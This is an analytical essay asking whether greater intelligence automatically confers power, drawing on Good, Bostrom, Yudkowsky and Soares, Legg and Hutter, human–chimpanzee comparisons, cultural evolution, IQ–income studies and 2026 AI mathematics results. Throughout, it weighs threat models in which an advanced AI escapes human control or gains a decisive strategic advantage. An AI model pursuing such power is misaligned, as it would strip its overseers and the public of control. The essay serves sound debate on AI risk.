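# Does Greater Intelligence Automatically Confer Power?

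## What the claim says and the steps it needs

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control assume that any sufficiently intelligent agent will end up with power over the world. The reasoning is that every obstacle such an agent meets is a problem with a solution, and the agent would be intelligent enough to find it. Few people defend the premise in this strong form, but weaker versions are central to the debate about AI risk, and people who accept them often mean something different by "intelligence" than people who reject them.

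The best-known early source is the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The writer Vernor Vinge quotes the passage in *Technological Singularity*, along with Good's forecast, which proved wrong, that people would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century. Good was in favor of building one, and claimed in the paper's abstract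 that human survival depends on doing so early.

Nearly all of that passage is about intellect, and it raises power only through the condition that the machine be docile. Later writers explicitly linked intelligence to power. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm report an argument, made by many researchers, that a self-improving AI could become so much more powerful than humans that nobody could stop it from achieving its goals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a system that outperforms humans at cognitive work in "virtually all domains of interest". He argued that some such system would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which no power on Earth could prevent it from doing as it pleased. The wording of both definitions comes from *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018),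 an essay that restates Bostrom's argument as a list of premises in order to attack it.

### Two meanings of intelligence

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts that someone asked him that spring what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that his answer had "basically defined intelligence as power", and that by that standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

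If intelligence means success at achieving goals, the claim that it confers power is close to true by definition. It then gives no information about what a machine that is very good at mathematics could do to anybody. If intelligence means reasoning and problem-solving, the claim is empirical, and it could hold for some goals and fail for others. Patel thinks that it fares badly. The most powerful people do not have the most of this kind of intelligence, and its correlation with extreme power might be weaker than that of height. That is a guess, and Patel offers no data for it. One reader of Patel's post replied that intelligence can be a strong input to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reply is fair, and it leaves the matter where Patel put it, as something to find out. Patel does not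 deny that an AI could seek power, only that getting better at coding and similar tasks brings much of it. (Patel's own account traces power mainly to authority and trust.)

The same slippage occurs in more careful writing. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* identifies three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans do, a single measurable quantity rather like IQ, and skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. It objects that different parts of the argument need different conceptions. A machine with every human cognitive ability would plausibly be good at persuasion, hacking and strategy, while one that was only good at planning might not be. But a fast, self-reinforcing rise in intelligence is easiest to imagine if intelligence is a single quantity, since separate skills might not rise together. A commenter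 on the essay replies that an AI could improve several skills at once, which weakens the last point but doesn't answer the charge of switching meanings. Bostrom's definition does assume part of the conclusion, since "virtually all domains of interest" presumably include persuasion and strategy, but it doesn't include the money, access or authority that those skills usually need to have any effect.

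Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In an online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they define intelligence as whatever does the work of predicting the world and steering it towards some outcome, and they warn readers not to think of "book smarts". Steering includes planning and design, but also achieving the outcome. Their example is the chess program Stockfish, which steers the board to checkmate whatever its human opponent tries. The distinction between planning and achieving hardly matters in chess, because a player who has found the right move can always make it. Outside games, someone can find the right move and be unable to make it, and a definition that covers both abilities can hide that gap.

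Several authors have tried to separate intelligence from power. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, defines intelligence as optimization power, the ability to achieve goals, divided by the resources used. Stalin would no longer rank highest so easily, because he had a whole state's resources to draw on. On this definition, optimization power equals intelligence multiplied by resources, so a very intelligent agent with almost no resources may still achieve little. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* makes a similar point about the body: an agent that loses its legs can achieve fewer goals, yet it would be odd to call it less intelligent. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* proposes that intelligence helps an agent choose and develop its plans as well as carry them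 out, while wealth or charisma helps mainly with carrying them out.

A definition close to that third proposal works best for asking whether intelligence brings power. Intelligence here means the ability to work out good predictions and plans, which is different from success at achieving goals.

### The Legg–Hutter score

The most exact definition in the field seems at first to belong to the other side. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed well-known expert definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is almost word for word what Patel said. They deliberately treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and leave open which capacities produce it.

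They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, keeping the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter think that seemingly any game, problem or test fits this mould. An agent's score is

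Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer program can describe, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight: an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. In words, the score is the agent's expected success across all computable tasks, with simple tasks counting for more.

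The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve preference. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter admit that no program can compute K in general, so people can reason with the score but can't calculate it exactly in a test.

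The formula measures success at achieving goals, but it removes two of the things that make success look like power. The first is luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins each of the first twelve notes, but on the thirteenth it gets the player shot. A dim player who had missed the pattern might say no and live. Yes was still the more intelligent answer on the evidence available, which is why the formula uses expected reward.

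The other is starting position. *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* objects that a billion dollars would vastly increase anyone's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments without making them more intelligent. A commenter replies that the money is part of the world, not the agent. The formula puts the same agent into every environment in turn, without its bank balance. This answers the objection to the formula, but not to the one-sentence definition that people usually quote. It also answers the example of Stalin, since his party and police were part of his environment.

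But once luck and position are gone, the score no longer indicates how an agent would do in one particular world. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, has a very low score but plays chess superbly. A high-scoring agent can also do badly in some environments. Even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, does not get the highest reward in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, and one could just as easily describe an environment that always gives none. Intelligence makes no difference in either. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a related criticism in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose fourteen authors include Legg and Hutter. The criticism is that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to act in ours.

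### Power, and the argument in five steps

Power needs a definition that doesn't depend on intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's site, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". Read literally, this definition would include a flood's power, so it helps to add that the agent must want the change. It also helps to specify that the ability includes acting through other people and against their resistance.

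Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about capability and power rather than "intelligence". They describe the worry about AI as having two steps: growing capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They say people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from acquiring dangerous power, and so try to make sure its aims are harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is more promising to keep capable systems from gaining power. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how reliably capability leads to power.

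That link contains several separate claims. No proponent sets them out in quite this form, so the following is a reconstruction:

1. A course of action that would achieve the agent's goal exists.
2. The agent can find it with the computation and data available.
3. The agent can carry it out from where it starts, with the money, equipment, access and allies that it has or can get.
4. Others cannot match it or block it.
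5. The agent can use what it gains to become more intelligent still.

The stock market, an example that Yudkowsky and Soares use for other purposes, shows how one step can hold while another fails. A series of trades that would turn a small sum into a fortune by next year certainly exists, and anyone will be able to identify it in hindsight. Finding it now requires predicting prices better than everyone else who is trying to. Carrying it out takes an account and some capital. Other traders also limit the gains. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* that buying on good information pushes the price up, so one piece of knowledge yields only a limited profit, and that rivals compete to act on it milliseconds sooner. Any remaining profit could pay for computers and research, but these might not produce a better trader.

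Steps 1 to 4 have to hold for the same plan. An argument that uses a spectacular plan to show that a solution exists, and a modest one to show that an AI could carry out a plan, has not shown that any single plan would work. But an agent needs only one plan that passes all four steps, so critics cannot refute the claim by showing that a particular plan, such as one involving tiny robots, would fail. Intelligence could bring a great deal of power even if step 5 does not hold. That step matters mainly to the version of the claim in which a small lead grows into a runaway one.

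### Limits that both sides accept

Nobody in this dispute thinks that a superintelligence could do everything. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are about as worried as anyone, say that even aliens with millennia more science than humans could not state the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. They add that people on Earth could not predict which way the aliens' estimate would be wrong. The aliens would already have taken into account how light hydrogen is, for example, so nobody could expect their estimate to come out 10 percent low for that reason. A limit on the more intelligent side is therefore not automatically one that the less intelligent side can exploit.

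*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* grants that intelligence is not one quantity, that abilities can hit bottlenecks and plateaus, and that gains in intelligence "may not always translate directly into gains in power". It denies only that these obstacles will conveniently appear near the human level.

As a rough illustration of superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues suggest a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. They still call it "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and they list six kinds of limit. The right-hand column below, which is not theirs, matches each kind to the steps it mainly affects.

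| Kind of limit | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light; the minimum energy cost of erasing information; ceilings on computing speed and on information storage | 2, 5 |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms, economies or the weather, where simulation is not precise enough to replace them | 2, 3, 5 |
| Physical manipulation | Arrangements of matter that finite space and energy do not allow; the time and energy that building takes | 1, 3 |
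| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge; measurements of finite precision | 2, 3 |
| Complexity theory | Problems whose worst cases demand impractical amounts of computation | 2 |
| Logic | Questions that no general procedure can settle | 2 |

All six would constrain even an agent that was alone in the universe. Because none of them concerns opponents, the list neither supports nor weakens step 4, which much of the disagreement depends on.

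The limits are also hard to turn into forecasts. Genewein and colleagues say that it is not easy to tell from them whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. They also note that bounds from complexity theory often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions frequently do well with far less computation. Whether the limits protect people depends on where each one lies. Extra intelligence gains little at a task if skilled people already perform almost as well as is possible. But if much better performance is possible, a superintelligence could be subject to every limit in the table and still have an enormous advantage. The dispute is over how large that advantage is, and at which tasks.

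## What differences in intelligence have done among species, societies and people

The past provides some evidence of how large an advantage intelligence brings. Animals of very different mental ability have shared the planet for millions of years, and for about a century researchers have tested people's reasoning and recorded how their lives turned out. None of this evidence involves a superintelligence, but no other long record exists.

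### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known argument from that record starts with chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on human decisions. Chimpanzees are stronger than humans, so humans presumably owe this power to their minds. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes this reasoning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and adds that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and a human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. An artificial system need not have these constraints, and could plan, learn and cooperate far better than people do. People might then depend on its decisions in the way that chimpanzees now depend on human decisions.

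François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, complained in an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion that its supporters treat intelligence as a kind of superpower. Yudkowsky (2017), in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, answered that this describes well how a human would look to a chimpanzee.

Yudkowsky argues that a more capable agent can have strategies that a less capable one would not recognize as solutions even if it heard them described in advance. His main illustration is an air conditioner. It compresses a gas, which makes it hot, and the gas gives off that heat outdoors. The cooled fluid then expands indoors, where it turns cold and absorbs heat from the room. Someone in 1517 could have studied the complete design and not recognized it as a way to cool a house until they saw it running, because nobody then knew how temperature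 depends on pressure. Yudkowsky thinks a similar but much larger gap separates humans from chimpanzees.

The air conditioner example is a good answer to anyone who feels safe because they can't think of a way for an AI to win. It is weaker as evidence about intelligence, because people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as people today and lacked only the discoveries that others made over the next five centuries.

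Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post whose author disclaims any expertise, objects that the argument rests on a sample of one. Chimpanzees also live alongside lions and leopards, which are less intelligent but kill them fairly often. The post's author knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent species in an area controls it. If power rose smoothly with intelligence, chimpanzees should have at least modest control over other species.

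The record looks more like a threshold that one lineage crossed. That is awkward for both sides, because it means a gap in intelligence can bring almost no power, as with chimpanzees and leopards, or nearly all of it. It also leaves open whether there is another threshold above the human level. The post's author considers this a real possibility but sees no reason to be 90 percent sure of it.

### Power from accumulated knowledge

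Culture is the main alternative to raw intelligence as an explanation for the threshold. A commenter on the same post quotes a passage from the book *Better without AI* in which David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says that technologies that gave humans much power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and that an increase in innate intelligence almost certainly played no part in the Industrial Revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see few biological differences between ancestral and modern humans, and attribute the growth in human power to better knowledge and tools. They say modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

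The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected much of the evidence for this view and discusses it in an interview with Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. Lost European explorers repeatedly starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. They had normal human brains and the technology of their day, but they didn't know which plants were edible or how to prepare them. In one Australian case, the explorers' camels escaped and did well, because camels can smell water from a mile away and detoxify food in their guts. Henrich says humans have lost much of that ability and depend on recipes instead.

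Bitter cassava shows how such a recipe can develop without anyone understanding it. The root contains cyanide. Rinsing makes it taste good enough to eat, but the poison still builds up over the years. South American populations developed a long process that removes the danger. Henrich argues that families who processed the root more thoroughly were healthier, and that others copied many of the habits of successful families, including their cooking. When people carried cassava to Africa without the full method, those who ate it suffered chronic poisoning. Similarly, Hadza hunters in Tanzania make good bows but could not tell researchers how using a different wood would affect them.

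Laboratory studies support the same conclusion. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews experiments in which chains of participants improve and pass on artifacts such as paper airplanes and baskets. The artifacts improve more over successive generations of participants when people can teach or talk, and when groups are larger or partially connected. In some experiments they improve even though the participants have no accurate idea why the design works, because copying successful solutions is enough. A group can therefore end up with an excellent design that no member was intelligent enough to work out.

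Henrich also doubts that the early humans who prevailed were individually the cleverest. Neanderthals had larger brains than the people who replaced them, and in primates a larger brain usually comes with greater problem-solving ability. Their replacements might have won through projectile weapons, or through institutions that connected more people. But Henrich says nobody knows for certain what gave them the advantage, and brain size is only a rough guide to ability.

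Chapman's dates are too late. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault examined stone tools from the last 3.3 million years and found that they stayed simple until about 600,000 years ago (Bownds, 2024, *Cumulative human culture began ~600,000 years ago, during the Middle Pleistocene*). The researchers define cumulative culture as improvements that build up over generations until people can use know-how that no individual could have invented in a lifetime. Hearths, blades mounted on handles and structures made from hewn logs also appeared in the Middle Pleistocene, the period of this change, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). Humans eventually used such skills to settle tropical forest and arctic tundra. Long before farming, they were much more powerful than chimpanzees, though much less powerful than they are now.

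### What kind of mind can accumulate culture

Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, but they have not built anything comparable to what humans have built. Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees for more than 30 years, thinks that a few of their techniques, such as cracking nuts with hammers and extracting honey from underground nests, developed in stages. But *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out that researchers have inferred this history without directly documenting it, and that the cases are minimal by human standards. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence that chimpanzees have accumulated improvements beyond tools with three parts.

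Giving apes human culture would separate the two explanations. The psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg came close to doing this in 1931, when they took an infant chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua kept pace with the boy on many tasks but never learned to speak. The experiment involved only one animal and lasted less than a year, but it suggests that exposure to a human upbringing is not enough.

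Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 toddlers, according to Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that the toddlers and chimpanzees performed very similarly on problems about the physical world. On social problems, the toddlers did much better than either ape. Herrmann's team took these results as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. But the toddlers were only two or three years old, while many of the chimpanzees were adults. Human reasoning about physical things improves a lot after that age, so the test can't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees are equally good at it.

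The toddlers were already better at the kind of skill that learning from others requires. Whether that counts as intelligence depends partly on the definition. Carlsmith's list of cognitive abilities includes communicating and cooperating, and a child who can absorb what a whole village knows will certainly make better predictions and plans. Copying alone isn't enough, though. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* describes a tournament between learning strategies in which attempts to improve on existing behavior often brought no net benefit. The best strategies included a way to judge when an attempt was worthwhile, and the researchers suggest that few animals have the cognitive abilities for that judgment.

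Late in the interview, Patel told Henrich that no amount of cultural evolution would lead chimpanzees to the scientific method. Henrich agreed that it would take "some gene culture co-evolution", a process in which useful knowledge favors brains that are better at learning, and those brains accumulate more knowledge. So the leading advocate of the cultural explanation accepts that the right kind of brain is necessary. When Chollet pointed out that children who grow up in the wild never develop normal human intelligence, Yudkowsky didn't deny that children need culture. He replied that there was no selection pressure for a mind that could do without other people, because other people were always there, and that this is little evidence of what an engineer could build.

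Each side can therefore explain one part of the record well. Human power has grown enormously since the Stone Age while brains have changed little, which supports the cultural view about that period. Humans and chimpanzees differ in both brains and accumulated knowledge, but the knowledge could not have accumulated without the brains. So intelligence was necessary for human power but produced it very slowly. Carlsmith concedes that an uneducated, unaided human would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

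This is less reassuring if an AI would not start out like that primate. A language model begins with much of what people have written down. It can also copy itself, whereas people spend some twenty years teaching each new adult. When Patel suggested that such systems could learn from one another far more efficiently than humans do, Henrich saw "great potential for expanding the collective brain", though he worried that a population of identical minds would lack the mistakes, chance meetings and outside shocks that have often produced new ideas. He also agreed with Patel that his own work makes a single all-powerful superintelligence seem less likely. The cultural explanation is thus a reason to worry less about a lone AI genius and more about large numbers of AIs that share what they learn.

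### Test scores and success in life

Comparing people has the advantage of holding species, and often society, constant. Chollet argued that if extra intelligence reliably brought power, people with extraordinary IQs would take over the world, but they don't seem to. Researchers have measured the relationship between intelligence and power many times, usually with income, wealth or leadership as a rough stand-in for power.

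Tarmo Strenze's *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (2007) combined studies that tested people's intelligence and followed them over time. Across nearly 60,000 people, test scores had a correlation of about 0.2 with later income. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that one quantity predicts the other perfectly. The correlation with education was much higher, at 0.56. Parents' social position and school grades predicted success about as well as test scores did, so some of the relationship between test scores and income may reflect family background, which affects both.

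Intelligence test scores predict income better than they predict wealth. Jay Zagorsky's *Do You Have to Be Smart to Be Rich?* (2007) used data on 7,403 Americans and found that test scores had a correlation of about 0.3 with income but only about 0.16 with net worth. After adjusting for other factors, Zagorsky found that each extra IQ point went with $234 to $616 more income a year. He could no longer detect any relationship with wealth, so some high scorers evidently earn well and spend the money.

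Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples in *Intelligence and Leadership* (2004) and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after adjusting for the scarcity of low scorers in many of the groups. The correlation was stronger when intelligence was judged by other people than when it was measured by written tests, so seeming intelligent apparently helps a person lead, regardless of their test scores.

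Sweden has unusually good data on people at the top of society, because for decades its military tested nearly every man at about 18. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer (2018) linked the scores of more than a million men to their careers. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, and in the top 5 percent when that score was combined with height and a psychologist's rating of traits such as emotional stability. A very large number of men who rated as highly on either measure never ran a large company.

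In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and colleagues (2017) found that elected politicians in the same records also scored higher than the population they represented. They scored higher than their own siblings too, so a privileged upbringing doesn't fully explain the difference. But the relationship between ability and success may weaken at high incomes. In *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners*, Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) studied 59,387 Swedish men and found that ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then leveled off. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

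To see what a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 would mean for a particular person, suppose that the correlation between IQ and income is 0.25 and that both follow a bell curve, which for income requires a suitable scale. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average and scores higher than about 98 percent of people. (A standard deviation measures how spread out a group is, and is 15 points on most IQ tests.) The best guess for that person's income is a quarter as far above average, or half a standard deviation, which is more than about 69 percent of people earn. The person still has a 30 percent chance of earning less than average, and about a 3 percent chance of being in the top 1 percent of earners, three times the usual chance. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in income (0.25 squared).

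Among humans, greater intelligence improves the odds of success but guarantees very little. That is enough to reject the claim that the more intelligent person automatically comes out on top. It is much less useful for predicting what would happen if the gap in intelligence were far larger.

A correlation depends on the range of people in the sample, and Yudkowsky argues that the human range is tiny. Newton and Einstein didn't have brains a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than everyone else's. They also couldn't have had a complex mental ability that other people lack. If an ability needed ten genetic components and each was present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. That is too rare for natural selection to favor the components, so complex abilities have to be nearly universal in a species. People then differ mainly in how well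 the same machinery works. Yudkowsky says Chollet's reasoning would also imply that no human could walk on the Moon, because the smartest chimpanzees failed to build rockets.

The best human play at Go was no guide to what a machine could do. The program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the game in three days, without any record of human play, and became far stronger than any person. Yudkowsky notes that no human could have reinvented the game's whole theory alone. Go is an unusually convenient test, though, because a program can easily play millions of games against itself.

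These are good reasons not to treat the human record as a ceiling, but they don't provide an alternative estimate. If we extend the line from the example above, an agent ten standard deviations above average in intelligence would have an expected income only about two and a half standard deviations above average, or roughly in the top 0.6 percent. That estimate isn't reliable, because the line could flatten, as it seems to among the highest-paid Swedes, or become much steeper, as it did somewhere between apes and humans. But anyone who expects extreme intelligence to bring extreme power has to expect the line to bend upwards, and needs a reason from outside the data on individuals.

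### Nations, and the case of Richard Trevithick

One possible reason, according to the economist Garett Jones, is that most of the benefit of intelligence goes to other people. In *National IQ and National Productivity* (2011), Jones reports that a rise of two standard deviations in one person's IQ predicts wages about 30 percent higher, while the same rise in a country's average score predicts wages about 700 percent higher. He proposes that people with higher scores save more, cooperate more readily and tend to support policies that help markets work. Groups of them can also run production processes in which one mistake ruins the product.

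In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty and was buried in an unmarked pauper's grave. Having many people like Trevithick nevertheless helped Britain build a global empire. His intelligence did bring a great deal of power, but to other people. The story is weak evidence, because nobody tested whether eighteenth-century Britons were more intelligent than their rivals, and Britain also had coal, capital and a navy.

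The statistics behind Jones's claim have serious problems. Much of this research relies on tables of national IQ that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen compiled from scattered studies, some of them small or unrepresentative. Lynn and Vanhanen had put the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa below 70. When Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas searched the literature again for *A Systematic Literature Review of the Average IQ of Sub-Saharan Africans* (2010), they put it at about 82 by British norms. They also doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Western countries. An error of that size for a large part of the world makes precise estimates of the effect hard to trust.

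Whether higher average IQ makes countries richer is just as uncertain. Rich countries can afford schools and disease control, and both raise test scores. Henrich notes that scores rose so much during the twentieth century that the average person of 1900 would get about 70 on today's scale. He regards IQ as a set of abilities suited to modern institutions, and thinks herders in northern Namibia, who must find their way across open country, need different ones. If prosperity raises scores, or good institutions raise both, a country's average score could predict its wealth extremely well even if it contributed little to that wealth.

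Jones and Joel Schneider (2010) tried to get around this in *IQ in the Production Function* by studying immigrants in the United States, who work under the same institutions wherever they come from. Immigrants' wages were about 1 percent higher for each additional point in their home country's average IQ score, similar to the figure for individuals. Jones and Schneider calculated that this direct effect on workers' productivity could explain about a sixth of global income inequality. The theory also predicts benefits to other people, which would add to this effect, but the immigrant data cannot confirm them because workers who move to the United States leave their old neighbors behind. Emigrants also aren't typical of the people in their home countries.

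The claim that intelligence matters more for nations than for individuals is therefore plausible but far from established. Patel still applies it to AI, and expects automated firms to beat their competitors "in normal capitalist ways" without any single AI outthinking everyone else. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, so this view does not come from doubt about how capable AI will become. One reader of the earlier post answered that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and transfer its memories. That affects who would end up with the power. Trevithick's ideas enriched other people because those people owned the mines and workshops that used them. Copies of one AI that shared a goal and controlled the firms they worked in could keep such gains within the group.

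## Whether the problem has a correct answer

The argument from intelligence to power starts from the assumption that some course of action would achieve the agent's goal. This kind of assumption is safest in mathematics. On the usual view, a precise mathematical statement is either true or false, and once someone has found a proof, others can check it line by line.

### Mathematics in 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can stop being smooth. OpenAI proved that it can, because under a smooth outside force the fluid's speed sometimes becomes infinite at some point. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin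 your career?* (2026). OpenAI had it certified in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* explains. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about a method he and Levent Alpöge were using, but OpenAI denied this. The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve, but not whether the proof is correct.

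Many other problems were resolved in the same months. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by djbinder (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a whole year was four. In November Alpöge, working with unreleased models from Anthropic, also proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the spacing of the prime numbers.

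A computer can check a proof that nobody understands. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes OpenAI's release of a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. To her, OpenAI's paper read like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics", but it came with a Lean certificate. Whether a proof passes such a check depends on whether it is correct, regardless of whether anyone finds it persuasive.

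That proof was part of an October 6 release covering 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63 percent of the results were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so more than nine in ten led to no published result. Those problems may well have equally definite answers that the model didn't find.

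Even in mathematics, somebody has to make the question precise first. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, some of them stated ambiguously. Thomas Bloom, who curates a list of them, had to work out the most sensible version of each one, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to the October release, Nicholas Williams points out that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. People had already done much of this work for the famous problems in djbinder's ranking.

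A correct answer can also be unwelcome. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21 percent, each showing that a proposed general statement is false. The question of whether a conjecture is true has an answer either way, but the task of proving it has a solution only if it is true. Likewise, the question of whether any plan would achieve a goal always has an answer, even if no such plan exists.

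### Judgment without an answer key

An agent seeking power would constantly have to choose between plans, projects and allies without anything like Lean to check its choices. Researchers face the same difficulty when they decide what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models make such choices about AI safety research.

Baig and colleagues used an AI model to write 135 research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and asked models which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60 percent of the pairs, when guessing would give about 50 percent. Other researchers agreed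 with that researcher on an estimated 77 percent. Most models did about as well as guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. In the same months, AI systems were solving famous mathematical problems.

These scores are harder to interpret than a failed proof because the "correct" answer is whatever a confident researcher preferred. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them. The researchers also agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time before discussion and filtering. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026),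 a similar test with 1,099 real research proposals, also lacks a firm answer key and uses labels derived from reviewers' opinions.

Still, some of the models' failures were plainly failures of judgment. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, even though the order has no bearing on which proposal is better.

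The proposals may well have a correct ranking that nobody can easily check. Somebody could carry out both projects in a pair and see which produced more useful results, but that would take months, and people might still disagree about what counts as useful.

### Wicked problems

Disagreement about what counts as success is normal in public policy. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced the term "wicked problems" for such cases in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). The political theorist Peter Levine, in *can AI solve “wicked problems”?*, summarizes their account in ten features.

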